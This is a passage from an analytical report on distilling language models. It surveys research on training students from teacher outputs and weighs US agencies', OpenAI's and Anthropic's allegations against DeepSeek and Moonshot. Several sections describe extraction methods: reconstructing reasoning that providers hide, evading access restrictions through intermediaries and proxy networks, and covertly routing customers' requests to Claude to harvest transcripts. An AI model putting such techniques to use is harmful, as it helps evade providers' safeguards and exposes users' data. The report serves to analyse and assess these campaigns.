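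About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts and rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger starting model improved the results, but adding more imitation data did not.

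The raters had been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the copy trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time. The first 20 million tokens of training raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 99%. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best copy produced an overview, a tidy list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its account was completely wrong. The researchers had also left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the ratings did not cover an area where the copies had not improved.

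Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% on that test before either kind of training. Training on the broad collection of conversations lowered its score to 15%, while training on the 6,000 targeted examples raised it to 27%, not far from ChatGPT's 31%. Part of both changes probably reflects the form of the answers, since the test is scored on a few exact words and chat training encourages paragraphs. Still, copying one narrow behaviour was clearly easier than copying ChatGPT as a whole.

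The paper's title is better known than its qualifications. Gudibande and colleagues thought imitation fell short because ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA, and an imitation dataset a thousand times smaller than a pretraining dataset could not make up the difference. They also wrote that if two groups had equally good base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained, one could easily copy the other's behaviour. In 2023 they knew of no openly available base model as strong as OpenAI's.

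### DeepSeek teaches smaller models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek used its own model, R1, as the teacher. Whether R1 had itself learned from American models is a separate dispute. R1 learned to reason at length through large-scale reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from that project to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Because DeepSeek owned R1, it could have used the model's output probabilities, but it trained the smaller models on text alone. An outsider who could read R1's full reasoning could have done the same.

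About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems. For each, an intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions, and DeepSeek kept only those that were correct, easy to read and didn't mix languages. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and came largely from the pipeline for DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens, almost 30 times as many as in the largest dataset in the Berkeley study. Mathematics and code accounted for about 92% of the tokens.

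The table shows the students' scores, with R1 and two American models from 2024 for comparison. MATH-500 tests competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Each score is the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
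| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |

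The smallest student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics but did far worse than them in science and programming. It had learned to work through competition problems but lacked the general ability of a large model. Scores rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and slowly after that. No student matched R1 on any of these tests, although the larger ones came within about three points on MATH-500.

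DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It ran RL directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 91.6% on MATH-500, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled model of the same size scored higher on all four benchmarks, by more than 25 points on AIME. In earlier trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, RL had produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

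The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of distillation. The RL model started with no worked examples, and later research suggests that even a modest number would have helped it. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training R1, which included the expensive searching. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

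### Why the two results differ

Written-out reasoning probably made the biggest difference. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on a teacher's full reasoning, but only 6.1% after training on final answers alone. On the harder MATH test, the figures were 44.2% and 10.4%. Part of the drop is probably because a student that sees only bare answers learns to answer without working anything out. ChatGPT's conversations in 2023 contained more than bare answers, but nothing like R1's thousands of tokens of trial, error and checking.

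The same experiment shows how much the starting model matters. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters, twice the size of the Qwen student, scored only 15.4% on MATH after training on full reasoning. In DeepSeek's table, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student roughly equals a Llama student more than twice as large. Qwen's models had probably seen far more mathematics in pretraining. These results agree with the Berkeley team's finding that a better base model helps more than extra imitation data.

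The goals also differed. DeepSeek aimed mostly at mathematics and code, and tested those plus science. The Berkeley team tried to copy everything ChatGPT could do, using whatever its users had happened to ask, and its tests included factual recall. DeepSeek's table includes no test of plain factual recall, so it does not contradict the 2023 finding that imitation adds little knowledge.

DeepSeek's filtering for correct answers, the obvious remaining explanation, seems to matter less than one would expect. The best evidence is an experiment in which nearly half of the teacher's answers were wrong.

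### A thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and recorded the reasoning and answers of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model whose reasoning was visible through the API at the time. They cut the set to 1,000 by dropping every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, then choosing from the rest across 50 subjects and favouring questions that had needed long reasoning. A grader found only 53.6% of the remaining answers correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model they were training to learn how to reason.

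Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. A technique unrelated to distillation then raised the score to 56.7% (17 problems). When the model would have ended its reasoning, software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The teacher scored 60.0% (18 problems).

Choosing the examples well mattered more than having many of them. A thousand examples chosen at random produced an AIME score of 36.7%, while the selected thousand produced 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 under the same conditions produced 53.3%, but took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. AIME has so few problems that this 3.3-point difference could easily be chance, and the two models scored almost the same on the 500 problems of MATH-500.

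Muennighoff and colleagues compare their model with other open attempts. All four students below have 32 billion parameters.

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Student's AIME 2024 score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 17,000 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

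The choice of teacher seems to explain the ranking better than the number of examples. A model trained on a thousand examples from Gemini scored higher than one trained on 17,000 from the weaker QwQ. Among models trained on R1's answers, one with 47 times as many examples as another scored 9 points higher. The teams used different methods, and each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small gaps mean little. But s1 gained more than 20 points from the first thousand examples, and nothing later in the table comes close to that gain per example.

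Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student could already reason, because its pretraining on trillions of tokens included a great deal of reasoning, and that the thousand examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the point more firmly, treating the result as evidence that reasoning is latent in the pretrained weights. The Berkeley team took a similar view in 2023, describing fine-tuning as a way to get a model to use knowledge it already has. The pessimists of 2023 and the optimists of 2025 therefore largely agree about what imitation does, but their base models had very different amounts to activate.

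If this is right, the student should gain more in skill than in knowledge, and it does. The ordinary Qwen model that s1 started from scored 26.7% on AIME and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond. Measured from those scores, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student closed about 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME but only 58% on GPQA Diamond, which also requires some knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology.

Larger open datasets followed, including *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), whose third version has 1.2 million reasoning examples. An earlier release, which used R1 as the teacher, has become a standard source of questions for distillation research. Anyone can now download billions of tokens of a strong model's reasoning without querying an American company, which makes it harder to tell from a model's behaviour alone where it learned to reason.

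### Scaling laws for distillation

A scaling law predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked one out at Apple for distillation during pretraining. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and they trained students on up to 512 billion tokens. They began with the usual form of the law for ordinary training:

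L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L is the model's cross-entropy on new text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a loss that no model can get below, and experiments determine the other constants. For a distilled student, the loss depends on the student's size, the number of tokens it learns from, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data matter only through that loss, so a small, well-trained teacher is as good as a large one with the same loss.

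With the same limited data or computing, a distilled student outperforms one trained in the ordinary way, up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough of either, ordinary training always does at least as well. Distillation is also worthwhile only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. For a company that needs one student and has no teacher, Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training. A company copying through an API is better placed, because somebody else has paid for the teacher.

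Some student models in these experiments outperformed their teachers. Others did worse when the teacher was too strong. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this "capacity gap" to a difference in how well the two models can learn, and a difference in size is only one example of that.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the firms in the advisory. Apple's student models were trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which API customers normally don't see, and they learned to predict general web text, whereas the alleged campaigns aimed at particular skills. No comparable scaling law exists for fine-tuning a large model on another company's answers. As in the experiments, though, a teacher probably helps most when the student is short of data or computing, so a firm with plenty of both would gain less.

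### Closed teachers and hidden reasoning

R1 shows its full reasoning, and Gemini did when the s1 team queried it. Most American models no longer show theirs, so 2026 experiments on closed teacher models are closer to the situation the agencies describe.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, the student's score rose from under 1% to 52–55%, depending on the teacher. Training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3.4%. The low starting score suggests that the untrained model mostly failed to give answers in the required form, so the gain in mathematical ability was probably smaller than it looks. On the harder MATH test, training on the teachers' reasoning produced scores of 12% to 16%, against 11% for questions and answers alone. The student was too weak to learn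 much from any of the three teachers. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped less than training on the full text, but generally more than training on answers alone.

A copier can try to reconstruct the reasoning a provider hides by having another model write plausible steps that lead to the teacher's answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.4 mini, whose visible summaries are about a quarter as long as its hidden reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 16.4% on MATH-500 after training on the summaries and answers, and 52.4% after training on the reconstructed reasoning.

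The 36-point difference overstates what the student learned from GPT-5.4 mini, since training on short answers can make a student worse. In the same paper, a Qwen model fell from 71.2% to 61.0% on MATH-500 after training on R1's answers alone. JEEBench, a test of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, gives better evidence that GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries helped, even though its reasoning stayed hidden. A Qwen student scored 19.7% after training on a small open model's reasoning, and 31.6% after training on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output with that small model's help.

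*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports smaller gains from a better-controlled experiment. The teacher was GPT-5.6-Luna, which shows final responses but no reasoning. Two copies of the same student trained on the same questions and responses, but one also received reconstructed reasoning. That copy scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K and 6.4 points higher on MATH-500.

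Training after imitation may matter more than these differences. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students trained on reasoning reconstructed from summaries performed about as well, after a round of RL, as students trained on the full reasoning. An imperfect version of the teacher's reasoning is enough if imitation only has to give the student a workable start. Any serious developer would run RL after fine-tuning, so experiments that stop at fine-tuning probably overstate how much hiding the reasoning protects a model.

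### Agentic tasks

The accusations against most of the firms mention software engineering, but until recently nearly all public distillation research was about mathematics. The fullest open study of agentic training is *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). Its training examples record a teacher model working through a task at a computer, including the commands it typed and the results it got back. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100,000 of these records. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, where a model has to repair faults in real software projects, and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Its average over seven tests rose from 22.8% to 44.8%, and it gained more than 10 points on four of the five tests that the researchers had set aside during development.

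The teacher for those records was GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.AI, one of the six accused firms. Raoof and colleagues chose it after comparing five teachers, using records from each to train the same kind of 8-billion-parameter student. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at the tasks, but its student came last, scoring 21.7% on a 100-task sample of SWE-Bench Verified and 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GLM-4.7's student scored 28.0% and 8.6%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also produced a better student than GPT-5.3-Codex did.

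One possible reason is that OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so a record includes what the teacher did but not why. GPT-5.3-Codex may also work in a way that a small model can't follow, which would be another capacity gap. The five teachers might well rank differently with a much larger student. But this is a rare public comparison of closed American and open Chinese teachers on agentic work, and it does not support the assumption that the highest-scoring model is the best one to copy.

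The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of teacher. Across 95 task sources, the student's score on the SWE-Bench sample varied by up to 30 points. Adding more records helped only if the tasks varied. When the researchers had the teacher repeat the same tasks, the student stopped improving between 31,600 and 100,000 records. When they reworded some of the tasks, its score on the SWE-Bench sample rose by 7.7 points over the same range. Adding more task sources did not reliably help. A million requests built from a few thousand underlying tasks could therefore be much less useful to a copier than the total suggests.

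As in mathematics, imitation worked best as preparation for RL. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 23.7% on the SWE-Bench sample after fine-tuning on a teacher's records, and 35.7% after further training with RL. The same Qwen model scored 1.0% after RL without any teacher, presumably because it had too few successes to learn from. RL worked here only after the student had trained on a fairly small number of the teacher's examples, although most of the final skill still came from pretraining and the student's own practice.

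### The experiment nobody has published

No public experiment trains a student of frontier size on tens of millions of exchanges with a closed model. The largest student described here has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as R1, and its teacher was an open model. Among the experiments with closed teachers, Chi and colleagues gathered the most replies, 200,000 from GPT-5-Chat, and their students had at most 14 billion parameters. Twenty million exchanges as long as DeepSeek's examples would total about 107 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used. For agentic work, Raoof and colleagues stopped at 100,000 records and say that training on millions "remains untested".

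*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) limited its distillation experiments to open-weight models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict automated collection of their models' outputs and the use of those outputs to train competitors. Most universities could not afford such experiments on those companies' models anyway. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that it tested fairly small models on mathematics alone, whereas real campaigns probably involve much larger student models and agentic coding.

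The published results give reasons to expect either large or small gains at that scale. Larger students learned more from R1, and better base models have made imitation more effective ever since the Berkeley study, so a student with hundreds of billions of parameters might learn skills that a small one cannot. But a model of that size also starts closer to its teacher and has less to gain. The returns on extra examples fell steeply in s1 at 32 billion parameters, and in the agentic study they fell whenever the tasks stopped being new. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the exchanges contain. A large student could keep improving for a long time on ten million varied programming tasks with working tests, but it would probably gain very little from ten million more answers to familiar maths problems.

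## The case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's campaign is the oldest that the NSA, CISA and FBI describe. They say the company has run "an organized distillation campaign" since at least late 2024 to make synthetic training data, and has targeted particular fields of knowledge to save on computing and research. They name twelve American teacher models and a range of abilities, from legal work to agentic functions. They say the campaign benefited V3, a general-purpose model, and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on top of it.

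DeepSeek became famous for R1, a model that seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recalls that many people called R1's release a Sputnik moment. The achievement would be much less impressive if DeepSeek took R1's abilities from American models, but most of the American models on the agencies' list did not exist when R1 came out.

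### The release dates

The table puts the twelve named teachers and the main versions of V3 and R1 in order of release.

| Release date | American model on the agencies' list | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| 26 December 2024 | | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| 24 March 2025 | | V3-0324 |
| 4 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | |
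| 14 April 2025 | "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", if these are GPT-4.1 mini and nano | |
| 17 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | R1-0528 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| 21 August 2025 | | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | | V3.2 |

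OpenAI never released a model called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. "Mini" could also mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, but the only "nano" model of that generation is GPT-4.1 nano. So two or three of the twelve teacher models were available before R1. The other nine or ten came out too late to have been used to train either of the original models.

The agencies also say that DeepSeek did this distilling "between late 2024 and mid-2025". Grok 4 barely fits that window. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, which is too late to count as mid-2025.

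The passage makes more sense if "R1 and V3" means two families of models. Eight of the twelve teachers were available before R1-0528, the last version of R1, although one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, came out only six days earlier. Eleven were available before V3.1, and all twelve before V3.2. Some of the abilities also fit the later versions better. The original R1 was poor at using tools, whereas DeepSeek advertised V3.1 as its first step towards agents. If this reading is right, the campaign ran until at least the autumn of 2025, and the agencies got its end date wrong.

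Alternatively, the agencies may have listed every American model they had seen DeepSeek query and attached the whole list to its two best-known products. Some of those queries could have been ordinary testing. DeepSeek's paper on V3.2 compares the model with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so DeepSeek must have had test results for both. But benchmarks usually need thousands of queries rather than millions, and testing would not explain a list of abilities that includes fine-tuning.

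The advisory's case is weakest for the models that matter most to it. It lists only two or three teacher models for the DeepSeek versions that unsettled the stock market, but many for the late-2025 versions, which few people outside the field noticed.

### What could have reached the original models

Just Security reports that in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither Microsoft nor Sacks published their evidence, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

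If the data did go to DeepSeek, it could still have reached V3, because fine-tuning comes at the end of training and takes very little time. It could hardly have taught R1 to reason at length, because GPT-4o was far worse than R1 at competition mathematics and did not write the thousands of tokens of trial and checking that distinguish R1. OpenAI's o1 did reason that way, but the agencies do not list it, and OpenAI hid its chain of thought from customers.

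DeepSeek says the reasoning came from reinforcement learning. It first trained R1-Zero from the V3 base model, using no worked examples. Software checked the final answers to mathematics and programming problems, and the training rewarded whatever reasoning had led to correct answers. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to over 70%. This method needs no teacher model, and other laboratories have since obtained large gains from similar methods.

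Unlike R1-Zero, R1 began its training with a few thousand long examples of reasoning, which DeepSeek used to make its writing more readable. In the first version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, DeepSeek says it obtained these partly by prompting "models" for detailed answers, but doesn't name the models. Yusuf Mahmood, who has written on AI for the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek's paper described using external data to improve R1. He may have had this passage in mind. DeepSeek could have used an American model, but the passage doesn't establish that it did, since DeepSeek had suitable models of its own.

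If DeepSeek trained V3 on GPT-4o's answers, they were more likely to be in the ordinary material, such as writing, translation and simple questions. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says that the company fine-tuned the model on 1.5 million examples. It says that an internal R1 model supplied the reasoning and that an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the rest, which people then checked. If that account is complete, DeepSeek did not use an American model as a teacher at this stage either. Outsiders cannot verify the account because DeepSeek released the model's weights but not the examples.

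### What DeepSeek told *Nature*

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper along with the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplementary material, DeepSeek says it trained the V3 base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately using synthetic data. It also acknowledges that some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

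This is quite plausible. People had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for almost two years, and any company that collected web text in 2024 would have picked up many of them. Those answers could also explain why V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which users noticed in December 2024 and which is often cited as evidence against DeepSeek. A model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers might do that, but so might one trained on millions of web pages where an AI model introduces itself as ChatGPT.

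DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on an older Alibaba model, released before o1, to address the suspicion that its own base model had already learned reasoning from another company's model. The older model also improved greatly. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told *Nature*'s news team that he could not completely rule out that R1 had used OpenAI's examples, but that other groups' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed them.

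DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI and the contents of pretraining, and only for the original R1 and its base model. It doesn't mention Claude or Gemini, or say whether a model such as GPT-4o wrote, graded or edited any of the fine-tuning material. Nine of the agencies' twelve teacher models could have contributed only to later versions, and DeepSeek has given no comparable account of those. The denial therefore doesn't address most of the accusation.

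There is a little outside evidence about one of those later versions, R1-0528. In June 2025 TechCrunch reported that Sam Paech, a Melbourne developer who builds tests for language models, had found that it favoured words and expressions typical of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made that model available in the spring, so the timing is consistent with distillation. But by then the internet also held a lot of text written by Gemini, although far less than by ChatGPT, and a change in word preferences cannot show how the text reached DeepSeek.

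### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts from February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a letter to the House Select Committee on China. Bloomberg, which saw the letter, reported in the Taipei Times (2026) that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and of using their outputs to train R1's successor. OpenAI said it had detected new and better-disguised methods of getting past its defences. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, says that OpenAI made the letter public and said the copying had continued throughout the year after R1.

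According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek staff wrote software to query American models and collect the replies for distillation, and that they got around OpenAI's access restrictions by sending requests through intermediaries. These allegations are the most useful because, if true, they would show that the staff intended to distill the models. Traffic figures alone can't show this, since a company may send a million prompts because its programmers like the product. However, OpenAI's letter describes only the methods, not the volume of use, which would be needed to judge how much DeepSeek gained.

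Eleven days later Anthropic put the number of exchanges at over 150,000. It said the traffic came from accounts with identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. The prompts targeted reasoning on varied tasks. Some had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and others had it write out the reasoning behind completed answers. Still others had it write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarian rule. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. Few customers other than a Chinese AI developer would need such replies in bulk, so these prompts slightly support the attribution.

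Anthropic's best evidence is that it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek using metadata from the requests. It has not published that metadata, but it risked its reputation on a claim that DeepSeek could easily have contested. A link to specific employees is also much harder to explain away than a shared proxy server. A researcher could have acted without the company's approval, but that is unlikely because the accounts were synchronised and shared payment methods.

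DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed that day to three Chinese firms, or less than 1%. How useful they were depends on what they contained. In the *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek describes training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 512 attempts per step. If all 150,000 exchanges had been grades, each covering one attempt, they would have been enough for about 293 steps, or under 3% of the run. A developer can get more use out of grades by training a separate grading model on them. DeepSeek says it trained R1's grader for helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs of answers, fewer than half the number of exchanges Anthropic counted.

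The traffic Anthropic detected could have improved part of a model, especially in subjects where software cannot check the answers. Such traffic could have been the core of DeepSeek's development, as the agencies claim, only if Anthropic missed most of it or most of it came from other providers. Both are possible, because Anthropic counts only what it detects and eight of the twelve named teacher models belong to its competitors.

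### The July 2026 campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026. That is about 860,000 a day, and the 14-day total is 80 times the total from February.

Anthropic says most of the method was also new. DeepSeek allegedly took requests from its own customers, passed them to Claude Opus without telling anyone, and kept the exchanges as training data. It allegedly chose customers who used its models through programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. It also allegedly found a way to recover reasoning that Claude normally shows only as a summary.

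This would provide the wide variety of realistic tasks needed to copy agentic ability, which a copier otherwise has to spend money on. In the open experiments with coding agents, repeating the same tasks soon stopped helping. Paying customers bring new tasks every day, with real files and errors. They would also have been getting Claude's help at DeepSeek's prices, which have usually been a small fraction of what Anthropic charges for Opus. If DeepSeek paid anything near the normal price, it lost money on every request, which makes sense only if the transcripts were valuable to it. Anthropic says that such networks often rely on stolen cards and access keys, in which case someone else would have borne the loss.

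Anthropic's report gives examples of user data that it says ended up on the servers of an American company. An employee of a Chinese technology company asked what they thought was DeepSeek to analyse internal documents, including the full specifications of a flagship AI programme. Engineers working for a Chinese city's police force were building a tool to compare people's movements with police records. A technician handling data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry exposed working passwords for a government database.

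Anyone who used DeepSeek through one of those tools in July 2026 and kept the replies could check part of this allegation by looking for signs that a different model had written them. The total is harder to check because Anthropic has to separate each firm's traffic before counting it, and it hasn't published how it does so. Anthropic reports that accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek, because several firms use the same proxy networks.

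The July campaign cannot support the advisory's claims about R1 and V3, because it came at least seven months after V3.2. It does make the general claim that DeepSeek distils from Claude more credible, and its scale comes much closer to fitting the word "industrial".

Anthropic's report also caused DeepSeek trouble at home. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether the two companies let sensitive user data reach Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that officials summoned all seven firms in Anthropic's report, questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, and had not decided on any penalty. The regulator is concerned about Chinese data leaving the country, not about American companies' rights. The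 inquiry does not mean that the regulator believes Anthropic, but it evidently did not consider the report an obvious smear, which is what other Chinese officials had called the agencies' charges two weeks earlier.

DeepSeek did not immediately answer the Associated Press, whose report appears in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and Stan found that the company had still made no public comment by 22 September. The Chinese government's defence does not quite match what DeepSeek told *Nature*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the Commerce Ministry's view that distillation is a common way for models to learn from one another. DeepSeek said in 2025 that R1 had not learned its reasoning that way.

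### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure is for V3, not R1. The company's technical report on V3 calculates it by multiplying GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The agencies complain, in a passage about R1, that the figure omits the "true cost" of distilled data. Just Security also attaches a figure of roughly $6 million to R1.

| Stage of V3's training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
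|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

According to the same report, the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the price of the hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. Anyone who quoted $5.6 million as the cost of building DeepSeek's technology was therefore badly wrong, but DeepSeek had stated what the figure covered.

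The *Nature* paper gives an additional cost of $294,000 for R1, calculated on the same basis. This includes $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for training R1 itself, and $10,000 for preparing fine-tuning data.

The cost that data from American models would have added can be roughly estimated by assuming that each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and that the provider charged $15 per million tokens, a typical price for one of Anthropic's mid-range models.

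| Amount of text | Output tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 exchanges (Anthropic, February 2026) | 300 million | $4,500 |
| 12.1 million exchanges (Anthropic, July 2026) | 24.2 billion | $363,000 |
| Enough to double V3's $5.576 million | 372 billion | $5,576,000 |

The first amount is less than 0.1% of V3's training cost. The second could be several times too low, because programming sessions involve long prompts, which providers also charge for, and Opus costs more than the price assumed here. But that use came far too late to have contributed to V3's cost. The last row is the most damaging to the agencies' argument. They say that six companies together took "billions of tokens" over nearly two years, but DeepSeek alone would have had to buy hundreds of billions by December 2024 to double its figure for V3's training cost.

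The agencies may be using "true cost" to mean the cost of building the teacher models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. A company that distills such a model benefits from that spending without contributing to it, and this is the American companies' real economic complaint. But DeepSeek did not pay that cost and then hide it.

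Amodei's estimate comes from an essay he wrote in January 2025, a few days after R1's release. He argued that V3's low cost was roughly what one should expect from the steady fall in the price of training, since V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older. He explicitly took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Amodei, whose company later accused DeepSeek, thus explained the $5.6 million without relying on distillation.

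Just Security reports that in February 2026 a senior American official said the United States believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. If so, the chips would be a large hidden cost of a different kind, and they would also explain some of the progress that the agencies attributed to copying.

Distillation might mainly have saved DeepSeek the cost of working things out for itself. By DeepSeek's figures, the final computing for that work on the original R1 cost under $300,000. The failed experiments beforehand surely cost much more, and a good teacher model would have spared DeepSeek some of them. Neither DeepSeek nor the agencies have said how much those experiments cost.

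## The case against Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI is a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse it of "a widespread distillation campaign" since at least mid-2025. They say it used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, released a year later. The second claim is more serious because Fable 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had ever offered to the general public. It is also fairly easy to check against the dates, because customers had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks when Moonshot launched K3.

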